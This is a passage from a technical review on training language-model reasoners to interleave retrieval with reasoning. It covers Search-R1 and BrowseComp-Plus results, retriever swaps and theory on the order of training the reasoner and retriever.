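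In 2025, Jin and colleagues got a very different result for prompted interleaving. They tested IRCoT, Search-o1 and single-lookup retrieval with the same Qwen2.5 models, the same dense retriever (E5), the same 2018 Wikipedia snapshot and three passages per lookup. Without further training, the seven-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model averaged 23.9% exact match over the seven test sets with IRCoT and 20.6% with Search-o1, both below the 30.4% it reached with a single lookup. After reinforcement learning in the Search-R1 format, the same model reached 38.5% with PPO and 39.6% with GRPO.

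Three of those seven sets (NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA) consist mostly of questions that one lookup can answer, so they give interleaving little chance to help. Averaging them separately from the four multi-hop sets gives these exact-match percentages:

| Method | 7B, single-hop | 7B, multi-hop | 14B, single-hop | 14B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no retrieval | 10 | 11 | 28 | 26 |
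| Single lookup | 44 | 20 | 43 | 17 |
| IRCoT (prompted) | 33 | 14 | 22 | 22 |
| Search-o1 (prompted) | 24 | 18 | 41 | 24 |
| Search-R1 (trained with PPO) | 47 | 32 | 51 | 38 |

Prompting a seven-billion-parameter model to interleave reasoning with retrieval worked less well than a single lookup, even on multi-hop questions, which interleaving is meant for. With a 14-billion-parameter model, interleaving scored five to seven points higher than a single lookup on those questions, but the model did better still when it reasoned without any documents.

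Model size can't fully explain the disagreement with the 2022 result, since interleaving also helped small Flan-T5 models. The set-ups differed in other ways. Trivedi and colleagues put up to 15 worked examples in the prompt, and for three of their four test sets they built the document collection from passages that came with the questions. Searching all of Wikipedia is harder, and a badly written query hurts the results more.

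The jump from about 20% to nearly 40%, with the same model and retriever, is good evidence that a small model has to learn how to interleave. It is weaker evidence that interleaving beats a single lookup, because the Search-R1 model, unlike the single-lookup model, was also trained on questions from NQ and HotpotQA. Such training helps even without search. The same seven-billion-parameter model averaged 18.1% when it answered directly and 27.1% after reinforcement learning with no search engine.

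Adding nine points to the single lookup's 30.4% gives 39.4%, which is level with Search-R1. But gains from training needn't be additive, and on the multi-hop sets alone the same calculation puts Search-R1 about five points ahead. The comparison doesn't include a model trained by reinforcement learning with a single lookup, which would settle the question.

### Stronger models and the price of extra lookups

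Newer models gain from interleaving with only a prompt to guide them. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to simply switching interleaving on and off. The experiment used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and 511,959 synthetic documents from a fictional company, such as emails, support tickets and meeting transcripts. In the single-lookup version, the model read the top five BM25 passages and answered. In the interleaved version, the model started from the same five passages because the software forced its first search to use the original question. The model could then search again or open a document.

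On 150 questions, interleaving raised the score from 54.8 with a single lookup to 69.4. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 9 to 20 points. A language model judged the answers for correctness and completeness. The share of needed documents found rose only from 65.6% to 72.4%, so some of the improvement probably came from reading further into documents that the first search had already found. Interleaving used about 101,000 tokens per question, 17 times as many as the single lookup.

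More searching can also do harm when the documents don't contain the answer. Wang and colleagues observed that a model given a single batch of passages tends to decline to answer, whereas one that keeps searching can reason its way to an unsupported answer. The agent in this case browsed files instead of using BM25.

Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, measured retrieval alone. Their agent, built at NVIDIA, starts with the results of an ordinary dense lookup, searches for anything missing, and returns a ranked list of documents. They scored the lists with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten. On ViDoRe v3, a set of business documents, the score rose from 64.4 for the single lookup to 66.4 with the open model gpt-oss-120b and 69.2 with Claude Opus 4.5. On BRIGHT, where finding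 the right document takes reasoning (for example, finding a theorem that helps with a mathematics problem), it rose from 38.3 to 41.3 and 50.8 with the same two models, respectively.

The same loop around the same retriever raised the BRIGHT score by 3 points with one model and 12.5 with the other. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from how long each model keeps searching. On ViDoRe, Opus 4.5 searched 9.2 times per query and gpt-oss-120b 2.4 times. The loop used a lot of compute with both models. The agent took 107 seconds per query on average, compared with 0.67 seconds for a single lookup, and read about 764,000 tokens.

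The overhead of interleaving varies a lot between designs. *AgenticRAG* (2026) also reports results on BRIGHT, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a recall@1 of 49.6% with repeated searching and 8.4% with a single search. Repeated searching used 52,300 tokens per query, 2.6 times the 20,400 used with a single search. On FinanceBench, which requires reading long financial filings, the ratio was 7.8. The interleaved system answered 92% of those questions correctly, close to the 94% it reached when given the right evidence directly. *Archi* (2026) reports that an agent supporting the staff of the CMS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gave better answers but took longer.

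On simpler material, repeated searching may not help. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on finance questions and on posts from an English grammar forum. The agent could repeat its search at any point. It did so for 10% of queries, and on average 53% of the documents these repeat searches returned were ones it already had. Its nDCG@10 averaged 43.9, below the 45.5 of a single lookup and well below the 49.5 of a fixed pipeline that rewrote the query once and reranked the results.

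Letting the agent reword the query helped on two other datasets, adding 8 points on NQ and 17 on FEVER, whose inputs are statements to fact-check, not questions. In these tests, improving the first query helped more than making a second one.

### Training with one search engine and using another

A reasoner like Search-R1's could learn behavior that works well only with the retriever it trained with. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training the same seven-billion-parameter model with four search engines over the same Wikipedia passages. One returned random passages. The others were BM25, E5 with a fast approximate index that sometimes misses the best match, and E5 with exact search.

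With random passages, the reasoner soon stopped searching and relied on its memory. With BM25, it searched more often as training went on, apparently to make up for poor results. With E5, it settled on a moderate number of searches. Average exact match over the seven test sets was 24.1% with random passages, 35.2% with BM25, 37.9% with approximate E5 and 43.0% with exact E5. But BM25 beat approximate E5 by 3 points on HotpotQA and 8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it also retrieved the answer more often on both sets.

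Each reasoner took that test with its own training engine. A low score could therefore mean that the reasoner learned less from a weak engine, or just that a weak engine found less on the day of the test. To separate the two, Jin and colleagues gave three of the trained reasoners each other's engines, and Google as well. The exact-match percentages on Bamboogle were:

| Engine in training | Tested with BM25 | Tested with approximate E5 | Tested with exact E5 | Tested with Google |
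|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 28.0 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 49.6 |
| Approximate E5 | 24.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
| Exact E5 | 31.2 | 40.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The reasoner trained with BM25 gained 14 points when tested with exact E5, matching the reasoner trained with exact E5. Changing the test engine moved each reasoner's score by 22 to 29 points, while changing the training engine moved it by at most 7, which could easily be chance on 125 questions. These results suggest that the reasoners had learned a fairly general way of searching, and that BM25 limited their scores mainly at test time.

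On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, averages stayed between 29% and 31% across search engines. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the average rose from 26% with exact E5 to 58% with Google. Google searches today's web instead of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so its results reflect a different document collection as well as a different engine.

The number of passages per lookup matters too. In the Search-R1 experiments, Jin and colleagues trained the same model with one, three and five passages, and it averaged 37.5%, 43.1% and 40.0%, respectively. With five, the reward rose fastest at first but later declined. They suggest that extra irrelevant passages can teach a reasoner to rely less on its search results. In the random-passage run, an extreme case of this, the reasoner learned not to use the search engine at all.

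Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When should I search more*, found a much closer fit between queries and retriever. Their system, ACQO, rewrites queries and doesn't interleave. A three-billion-parameter model turns the user's question into up to three queries before it sees any results, and its reward depends on how high the needed documents rank. Wen and colleagues trained one version with BM25 and another with ANCE, a dense retriever.

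The two versions developed different query styles. With ANCE, the model tended to write several queries phrased as natural questions or statements, while with BM25 it tended to write a single query listing all the relevant keywords. For the Citibank question, the ANCE version might write "When was Citibank founded?" and a separate question about the president, while the BM25 version might write "Citibank founded year president United States". When Wen and colleagues gave either version the other's retriever, retrieval got significantly worse.

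Untrained models show the same dependence on the retriever. Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1, a large general-purpose model, split HotpotQA questions into sub-queries, which people usually consider good practice. Compared with searching for the unchanged question, this raised the share of needed documents in the top ten from 74.8% to 82.5% with ANCE but lowered it from 88.9% to 86.6% with BM25.

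Changing the retriever hurt ACQO but not the interleaved reasoners, and the training signal is one likely reason. ACQO's reward comes directly from the retriever's ranking, so quirks of that ranking shape its queries, whereas Search-R1's reward depends only on the final answer. An interleaved reasoner can also read a poor result and search again, while ACQO has only one attempt. The two studies also differ in model, retrievers and scoring, so these explanations are guesses.

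These experiments don't show which order of training is best, because all of them used a ready-made retriever and kept it frozen. If the reasoner and retriever depend strongly on each other, that is a reason to adapt them to each other, but alternating and simultaneous training both do that. Choosing between the two requires an experiment that varies only the schedule, with the same starting reasoner and retriever and the same amount of compute. The random-passage run does suggest that a reasoner shouldn't start learning with a useless retriever, though ordinary BM25 is already far better than that.

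### Swapping retrievers under research agents

Bamboogle and HotpotQA questions need about two lookups. BrowseComp, from OpenAI, is much harder. Its 1,266 questions are meant to be hard for both people and language models to answer by searching the web. BrowseComp relies on live web search, which changes from day to day and doesn't let anyone replace the retriever. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turned the benchmark into a controlled test.

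For each question, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model find web pages that supported the answer. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages proved every clue, and 830 questions passed. To make the search difficult, the researchers added pages that Google returned for fragments of each question. The fixed collection contains 100,195 documents, with about six pieces of supporting evidence per question. For each search, every agent gets the first 512 tokens of each of the top five documents.

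Here are the shares of correct answers with BM25 and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever with eight billion parameters:

| Reasoner | BM25 | Dense retriever | Searches per question (BM25 / dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23 / 22 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 26 / 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19 / 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10 / 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 10 / 9 |
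| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Search-R1 (32 billion parameters) | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 / 1.7 |

These scores date from August 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the comparisons between columns will stay useful longer than the scores themselves. The better retriever helped every reasoner, and most needed slightly fewer searches with it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 more than doubled their scores. GPT-5 gained less, 14 points, because it could already find much of the evidence with BM25.

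Interleaving can also be roughly compared with a single lookup. With the entire question as the query, BM25's top 100 results contained 4.7% of the supporting documents, and the dense retriever's contained 47.7%. GPT-5 retrieved about the same number of results in total, through some 22 searches that returned five documents each, and found 61.7% of the supporting documents with BM25 and 79.0% with the dense retriever. Interleaving therefore shrank the gap between the retrievers from 43 points to 17.

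Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found the same effect when they put a weaker embedding model into their agent. With gpt-oss-120b doing the searching, the weaker model's deficit fell from 8.5 points to 4.0 on ViDoRe and from 18.7 to 7.4 on BRIGHT. A reasoner that can rephrase its query and search again partly makes up for a weak retriever, but each attempt takes time and tokens.

For the lowest-scoring models in the BrowseComp-Plus table, the reasoner limits accuracy. When Chen and colleagues skipped retrieval and gave the models all the supporting documents, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%. Qwen3-32B could therefore use the evidence well when it had it, but it searched less than once per question on average, even though it was prompted to use the search tool.

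Although the Search-R1 model was trained with reinforcement learning to search, it still stopped after fewer than two searches, perhaps because its training questions seldom need more. How well a model interleaves reasoning with retrieval seems to depend on the kind of question it was trained on.

A single model also gets more questions right when it searches more. With the dense retriever, the smaller gpt-oss-20b went from 1.9 searches per question and 13.4% accuracy at low reasoning effort to 23.9 searches and 34.6% at high effort. The high setting also lengthens the reasoning between searches, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra searches alone.

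Because of concerns that the BrowseComp-Plus collection is small and takes its distracting documents from search results for the same questions, Chen and colleagues enlarged it to 9.8 million documents with general web pages. The dense retriever still outperformed BM25, but by a smaller margin. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25 and fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the dense retriever. They tested the larger collection with only the two weakest reasoners.

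Several 2026 papers build on the benchmark. *Question's Gambit* (2026) still uses the GPT-5 and o3 results as reference points. *CORE* (2026) also runs the questions over ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token web collection unrelated to the benchmark. Others replace the retriever with one designed for agents. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) includes AgentIR-4B, which embeds the agent's current reasoning together with its query. *ITER* (2026) compares an ordinary embedding model with versions trained on agents' search histories.

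Dense retrieval doesn't always outperform BM25. On the fictional company's documents, Wang and colleagues found that a single BM25 lookup scored 50.5 over all 500 questions, while a dense lookup scored 29.9. Company questions often contain exact names and codes, and the collection includes decoys that are similar in topic to the right document but give the wrong version or date. Their dense retriever also had only 0.6 billion parameters, compared with eight billion for the one in the BrowseComp-Plus table.

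Wang and colleagues also swapped the search tool in their agent. One version could only list folders, search files for an exact string and open them, as coding assistants do. The other used BM25. With 1,144 documents, the file-browsing version scored 87.1 and the BM25 version 90.1. With 511,959 documents, the scores were 36.9 and 69.4, and the file-browsing version used nine times as many tokens. Its searches return matches in no order of relevance, so the right document gets harder to reach as the collection grows. It still answered well once it found a relevant document.

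In code search, by contrast, the choice of search tool made almost no difference. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the files that needed editing to fix a software problem. Over 96 tasks, its exact-match score varied by no more than about 0.04 between plain string search, a keyword index and a dense index. When the language model and its set-up were changed, the score ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, although that comparison used only 30 tasks.

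In the same work, the tools did return different results on single lookups. Keyword search beat dense retrieval on 21% to 24% of queries, and always picking the better of the two would have scored about 9 points higher in nDCG@10 than dense retrieval alone. But none of the classifiers or language models tested could predict from a query which tool would do better.

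## Theoretical reasons why the order of training could matter

There are theoretical reasons to expect the order of training to affect both the reasoner's skills and how well the reasoner and retriever work together. Most of the formal results come from simpler settings than interleaved retrieval, and some don't apply well to it.

### Learning to search before learning to answer

A reasoner can't find the answer to the Citibank question in its passages if none of them mentions Madison. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue for staged training because of this dependence. Each query builds on earlier results and the answer builds on all the results, so they train the reasoner to retrieve passages that contain the answer before they train it to answer correctly.

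Counting queries shows how strong the dependence can be. A reasoner that can read the first result needs only two lookups. If it knew nothing about the bank and had to fix all its queries in advance, it would need over 200, to look up who was president in every year since 1789. More generally, if each intermediate fact has m possible values, a chain of h lookups takes h queries when each can use the previous result, but may take 1 + (h − 1) × m when all are fixed in advance.

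What a model learned in training can reduce the number of lookups it needs. *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible* (Blum, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) represents facts as a graph of n entities joined by links, some of which the model learned in training. Answering a question means finding a path between two entities, and each lookup returns a random true link from a chosen entity. If the learned links form one large cluster that contains at least a share γ of every entity's true neighbours, the expected number of lookups is at most 2/γ, or eight when γ = 0.25, however large the graph is. If they form only small, scattered clusters in a random graph, the number of lookups grows at least as fast as √n. Even when the model has learned every link but one, the number of lookups grows in proportion to n if the missing link is the only bridge between two halves of the graph.

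This is the closest formal result to a comparison of adaptive and one-shot retrieval, but it doesn't make that comparison. The efficient algorithm queries only the two entities named in the question, and it uses the results to decide when to stop, not to choose what to look up next. The result also assumes a retriever that returns random links, whereas real retrievers rank passages by similarity.

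Evidence from real questions is mixed. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports that its system's cumulative F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 21.2 after one retrieval step to 43.6 after two. But the share of questions the system had finished also rose, from 36.6% to 77.5%, so its F1 per finished question barely changed. The gain came from finishing more questions, some of which might not have needed the second step. *RASER* (2026) compares a single lookup with methods such as IRCoT and Self-Ask, question by question. It found that many multi-hop questions did not clearly benefit from extra retrieval, either because one lookup was enough or because every method failed.

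One reward could improve both querying and answering, even where the answer depends on earlier evidence, because every trajectory contains both queries and an answer. The better argument for separate training stages is that outcome rewards are sparse. Suppose an untrained reasoner writes a good first query 20% of the time, a good second query 20% of the time, and a correct answer half the time when it has both passages. It then succeeds in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2% of attempts. With five attempts per question, all five fail for about 90% of questions, and those questions provide no learning signal for GRPO.

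With a reward for finding the first passage, 67% of questions would have both successes and failures. If training raised both query rates to 60%, the reasoner would answer correctly in 18% of attempts, and the outcome reward would then give a usable signal on 63% of questions. These rates are invented, but in general, learning early skills makes later rewards less rare.

This supports adding a retrieval reward, but a single stage could also do that by combining it with the outcome reward. Wang and colleagues argue that mixing the two gives the model confusing training signals. With equal weights, an attempt that finds the evidence but answers wrongly scores 0.5, and so does a lucky guess with no evidence. GRPO gives both the same advantage, although the first needs a better answer and the second needs better retrieval. Separate stages avoid this tie, but the first stage can run too long.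 In Wang and colleagues' experiments, exact match peaked after about 50 steps of search training and then dropped abruptly, while retrieval kept improving.

### What the retriever can learn from answers

A retriever can learn from labelled examples of relevant passages, but question sets often lack them. The alternative is to learn from whether its passages help the language model answer. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, formalise this for a single lookup. Let x be the question, z a document and y the correct answer. The probability of answering correctly is

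p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

This is the marginal likelihood. For each document, it multiplies the probability that the retriever picks it by the probability that the language model answers correctly after reading it, and then adds up the results. The retriever turns its relevance scores f(x, z) into probabilities:

p(z | x) = exp f(x, z) ÷ Σ_z′ exp f(x, z′)

Training raises log p(y | x). The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, and only p(z | x) depends on the retriever's parameters, so

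∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) × ∇p(z | x) ÷ p(y | x)

Raising one document's score takes probability away from the others:

∇p(z | x) = p(z | x) × [ ∇f(x, z) − Σ_z′ p(z′ | x) × ∇f(x, z′) ]

Substituting this and collecting the terms for each document gives

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × [ p(y | x, z) ÷ p(y | x) − 1 ] × ∇f(x, z)

The update promotes a document if the language model is more likely to answer correctly with it than with an average document from the retriever's current distribution, and demotes it if the model is less likely to.

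Suppose the retriever gives three passages probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the language model answers correctly with probability 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 after reading them. The weighted average is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.2. The weights on the three score gradients are −0.25, −0.15 and +0.4, so training raises the third passage's score and lowers the other two.

The factor p(z | x) limits this kind of learning because a useful document that the retriever almost never picks gets almost no increase in its score. The formula also covers only one lookup. REALM sums over eight candidate documents per question, but two lookups with eight candidates each allow 64 combinations and four allow 4,096, before counting the different queries the reasoner might write. An interleaved system can sample a few trajectories and raise the scores of passages retrieved in the better ones, but this gives a much noisier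 estimate of the gradient.

### Starting with a useless partner

Guu and colleagues describe a vicious cycle that can start when the retriever's embeddings are poor. The retrieved documents are unrelated to the question, so the language model learns to ignore them, and its probability of answering correctly no longer depends on which document it receives. In the gradient above, p(y | x, z) then equals p(y | x) for every document, so every bracket is zero and the retriever stops learning. REALM avoids this by warm-starting the retriever.

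The reasoner stopped searching in the random-passage experiment, which is the first half of this cycle. In an interleaved system this would be even worse, because the retriever would no longer receive any queries to train on.

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) trains a classifier and a retriever on an artificial task. The classifier had to decide which of two numbers appeared more often in a sequence, and the retriever fetched notes that indicated which numbers to count. Training both from the start failed. Performance was best when the classifier first trained for several passes through the data with the retriever frozen. Adding random noise to the retriever's initial parameters could quickly make retrieval unlearnable, as could starting from a general language encoder that had not been trained to compare sentences.

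In another experiment on this task, a retriever trained with the classifier beat a frozen one by about seven points. This result favours starting in stages and then training both parts together over training in stages throughout. Modern interleaved systems usually begin with a capable language model and a ready-made retriever, so they are less prone to the cycle than systems whose retriever starts from scratch.

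### A toy case in which the order decides the result

Two competent parts can still be badly matched. In this invented example, the reasoner writes its queries as full questions with probability p and as keywords otherwise. The retriever is tuned to questions with probability r and to keywords otherwise. The system succeeds 80% of the time if both use questions, 60% if both use keywords and 30% if they differ. Its overall success rate is

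V = 0.8pr + 0.6(1 − p)(1 − r) + 0.3[p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]
= 0.6 − 0.3p − 0.3r + 0.8pr

Raising p changes V at the rate −0.3 + 0.8r, so writing more questions with the reasoner raises V only if r is above 0.375. Likewise, making the retriever favour questions more raises V only if p is above 0.375. Suppose training starts at p = 0.6 and r = 0.2, where V is 0.456.

| Schedule | What happens | Final success rate |
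|---|---|---|
| Fully optimise the reasoner, then the retriever | p falls to 0, then r falls to 0 | 0.6 |
| Fully optimise the retriever, then the reasoner | r rises to 1, then p rises to 1 | 0.8 |
| Update both in equal small steps | p dips to about 0.52 while r rises past 0.375, then both rise to 1 | 0.8 |

A reasoner trained first learns to write keyword queries, because the retriever generally works best with them. The retriever then adapts to those queries, and after that neither part can improve unless both change.

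Which component to train first depends on the starting values. If they are swapped, training the reasoner first reaches 0.8 and training the retriever first ends at 0.6. Small simultaneous steps reach 0.8 only if p + r starts above 0.75. From p = 0.5 and r = 0.2, they end at 0.6, while training the retriever first still reaches 0.8.

The order matters because of the term 0.8pr. Without it, the best value of p doesn't depend on r, the best value of r doesn't depend on p, and every order ends in the same place. So the order can matter only where the parts interact, and even then it may not matter. For example, all three schedules reach 0.8 when they start from p = r = 0.6.

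This example is only an illustration. Each part of a real system has millions or billions of parameters. It is also uncertain how strongly real reasoners and retrievers interact. Jin and colleagues' interleaved reasoners worked well with retrievers not used in their training, but Wen and colleagues' query rewriter did not.

### Fixed and moving partners

Freezing one part while training the other gives the part being trained a stable problem to solve. Lin and colleagues describe search as a Markov decision process, in which fixed probabilities determine what follows each action. A frozen retriever fits this description. If the retriever is also learning, the same query can return different passages later in training, and what the reasoner learned from earlier trajectories may no longer hold.

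How much this matters depends on the size of the updates. *Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis* (2025) distinguishes simultaneous updates from alternating ones, in which one agent finds its best policy before the other responds. If both parts of the toy system switch simultaneously to the best response to the other's old behaviour, the reasoner changes to keywords just as the retriever changes to questions. Both switch back in the next round, and the pattern repeats, so they never match and the success rate stays at 0.3. Small steps avoid this because neither part moves far before the other can respond.

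*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, under ideal conditions, updating cooperating agents one after another never lowers their expected joint reward. Each update maximises the agent's estimated gain minus a penalty for moving away from its old behaviour. Leaving the behaviour unchanged scores zero, so the best update scores at least zero. The sum of these scores is a lower limit on the team's improvement, so the improvement can't be negative. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Multi-Level Communication* (2022) and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) give similar results for updating one agent while the others stay fixed.

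Steady improvement doesn't have to lead to the best result. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that if every update order has some chance of occurring, training approaches Nash equilibria, states in which no agent can do better by changing alone. In the toy system, training the reasoner raised success from 0.456 to 0.54, and then training the retriever raised it to 0.6. The system was then at a Nash equilibrium, so success got stuck below 0.8.

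These theorems apply only partly to interleaved retrieval. A reasoner and a retriever can share a reward for the correct answer, as the theorems require. But many retrievers learn from a separate ranking objective and return a fixed top k instead of sampling passages as a reinforcement learning agent would. The theorems also assume accurate estimates of each update's effect. *Order Matters* (2023) adds that updating agents in turn on the same batch of trajectories does not guarantee improvement for each individual agent. An alternating schedule may therefore need new trajectories after each turn, which requires more searches.

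The theorems also don't show that simultaneous training is worse. If both parts follow the exact gradient of one smooth objective, small enough simultaneous steps don't lower that objective either. Some algorithms depend on simultaneous updates. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026), all agents update together around a shared reference policy, and updating them one by one would keep shifting that reference.

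In *ShiftRAG*, Ko, Jeong and Kim (2026) give formal arguments specific to retrieval and test them. Their system uses one language model for both retrieving and answering, with a small set of added weights to adapt it to each task. When answering, the model receives the retrieved text and "soft tokens", which are vectors computed from the retriever's embeddings. Any change to the retriever can therefore change the model's input when it answers, even if the retrieved text stays the same.

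If both tasks share the same added weights, a small joint step of size η changes the retrieval loss by approximately

−η × ( ‖g_R‖² + λ × g_R · g_A )

where g_R and g_A are the gradients for retrieving and answering, and λ is the weight on answering. When the gradients point in conflicting directions, their dot product is negative and training on answers undoes some of the progress on retrieval. Ko and colleagues measured such a conflict in 84.2% of the first 500 updates. Separate weights remove it, but the answering loss can still drift as the retriever changes. They prove that this drift is at most a constant times the size of the retriever's update, so it is zero if the retriever is frozen.

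The exact-match scores on HotpotQA follow the predicted order:

| Schedule | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 13.0% | 47.3% |
| Alternating | 22.0% | 52.2% |
| Retriever first, then answering | not applicable | 56.1% |

With separate weights, alternating training and training the retriever first each took about 10 hours, so training time doesn't explain the four-point difference between them. But ShiftRAG does a single lookup, and its soft tokens make it unusually sensitive to changes in the retriever. Most interleaved systems pass only text between two separate networks, so the conflict over shared weights doesn't arise. A small change to their retriever may leave the top three passages unchanged or replace one entirely, so the smooth limit on drift doesn't apply. The proof also only limits the drift and doesn't show that the drift is harmful.

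### Learning together: adaptation, credit and stale indexes

Training the reasoner and retriever simultaneously lets each adapt to the other's current behaviour. The reasoner can learn which queries work as the retriever changes, and the retriever can learn from the queries the reasoner now writes. Alternating training also allows this, but with a delay, and training one part for a long time before switching can fit it too closely to a version of the other that is about to change.

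Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-dependent Retrieval-Augmented Models*, propose an objective for training both parts together without labelled documents. It is the average answering loss over the documents the retriever might choose:

L = −Σ_z p(z | x) × log p(y | x, z)

Lowering L lowers an upper bound on −log p(y | x), the loss that corresponds to the marginal likelihood. They prove a bound on how far the trained retriever and answering model can fall short of the best possible system. This bound combines the error from finite training data with the errors from each model's limited capacity.

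The proof assumes one document per question, a fixed list of possible answers, and training that reaches the exact minimum of the training loss. Because of the last assumption, the proof can't show whether the order of training matters, since its guarantee is the same for every schedule that reaches the minimum. In the toy case, training the reasoner first never reaches that minimum.

Their experiments suggest that the best schedule depends on the objective. On NQ, they compared simultaneous training with training the answering model first and the retriever second, for nine combinations of model sizes. With their objective, approximated over the top-ranked documents, simultaneous training scored 1.4 to 3.4 points higher in all nine comparisons. With perplexity distillation, which trains the retriever to match how useful each document was to the answering model, simultaneous training scored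 0.7 to 4.0 points lower in all nine.

Simultaneous training also makes it harder to assign credit. If an answer is wrong, the reasoner may have written a bad query, or the retriever may have ranked the right passage fourth when the reasoner sees only three. If the success rate rises after both have changed, it is unclear which change helped. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) warns of retrieval collapse and feedback loops in joint training, but also credits joint training with better coordination.

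Freezing one part shows which part's learning changed the average score, but either part can still cause a single failure. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* addresses this problem for a pair of agents, a thinker and a solver, by comparing their joint result with the solver's result alone. A similar method for retrieval could generate one answer with the passages and another without them, though this would take extra computation. GRPO adds another difficulty because it compares attempts at the same input. Several attempts at one question soon lead to different queries, so the retriever has no ready-made group of results for the same query to compare.

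Stale indexes are a more practical problem. REALM recomputed its document embeddings in the background about once every 500 training steps. When Guu and colleagues made these updates 30 times less frequent, exact match on NQ fell from 38.2% to 28.7%, below the older ORQA system's 31.3%. The share of questions whose answer appeared in the top five retrieved passages, measured before fine-tuning, fell from 38.5% to 15.1%.

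Training the passage encoder makes the existing index stale under any schedule. Alternating training can rebuild the index once at the end of each retriever turn, so the reasoner always trains with an up-to-date index, although a long retriever turn may also need rebuilds partway through. Simultaneous training has to either keep rebuilding the index or use stale results. Training only the query encoder or a reranker avoids the problem under either schedule.

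## Experiments on training the reasoner in stages

The experiments in this section keep the retriever fixed, so any effect of the order of training stages has to come from the reasoner's skills. Most of the training schedules teach the reasoner to search first and to answer second. Others teach it to solve problems before it learns when to search, or start with worked examples and move on to trial and error.

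To show that order matters, a study needs a control run that uses all the same rewards and questions from the start, with the same amount of training. It also needs several runs per schedule, because reinforcement learning can be unstable. None of the experiments below fully meets that standard, though one comes fairly close to matching the amount of training.

### Rewarding the search itself

R1-Searcher's first stage rewards the reasoner for searching at least once and for following the required format, and its second stage rewards the F1 of the answer. When Song and colleagues left out the first stage with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model stopped searching and answered everything from memory. They mention this in a list of problems with designing the rewards and give no score for the run.

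The observation is believable, since reinforcement learning can't strengthen searches that the reasoner never makes. The second-stage reward may even discourage searching, because a faulty format loses 2 points and a perfect answer earns 1. A reasoner that can't yet reliably format a query is safer not writing one.

Other models, including Search-R1, learn to search without such a stage. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller Llama model, with three billion parameters, on the outcome reward alone. After training, it searched for nearly everything, skipping the search on only about 1% of the questions it could have answered from memory. So the failure that Song and colleagues saw isn't a general property of Llama models, and their prompt or format penalty may have contributed to it.

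Jin and colleagues saw a similar failure in a different kind of model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which specialises in long reasoning. It rarely searched early in training, so it had few successful searches to learn from, which is the problem a search-first stage is meant to address. With PPO, it learned slowly and averaged 34.4% exact match over the seven test sets, against 43.4% for the Qwen2.5-7B base model. With GRPO, its training collapsed and it averaged 10.0%, against 42.0% for the base model.

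A base model needs to learn the output format, which is part of what R1-Searcher's first stage teaches, but it doesn't need a separate stage to do so. Jin and colleagues added a format reward to the outcome reward and kept both throughout training. Average exact match rose from 30.3% to 38.9% for the three-billion-parameter base model with PPO, and from 35.0% to 42.0% for the seven-billion-parameter base model with GRPO. Instruction-tuned models of the same two sizes, which already follow formats fairly well, gained in one run and lost in three.

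R1-Searcher's stages also differ in both reward and question difficulty. Song and colleagues sorted questions by how many attempts Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed to answer them correctly. The first stage used only medium questions, which took 10 to 20 attempts. In the second stage, 4,500 of the 8,148 questions had taken more than 20. Because the questions became harder when the reward changed, comparing training with and without the first stage would mix the effects of the two changes.

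Song and colleagues measured the effect of difficulty within the second stage. When they replaced the hard questions with medium ones, the share of answers containing the reference fell from 60.8% to 58.8%, averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. The choice of answer reward mattered far more. Training on F1 gave 60.6% on the same measure, compared with 39.7% for exact match, a much larger difference than any effect of order in this section.

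### Finding the evidence, then answering

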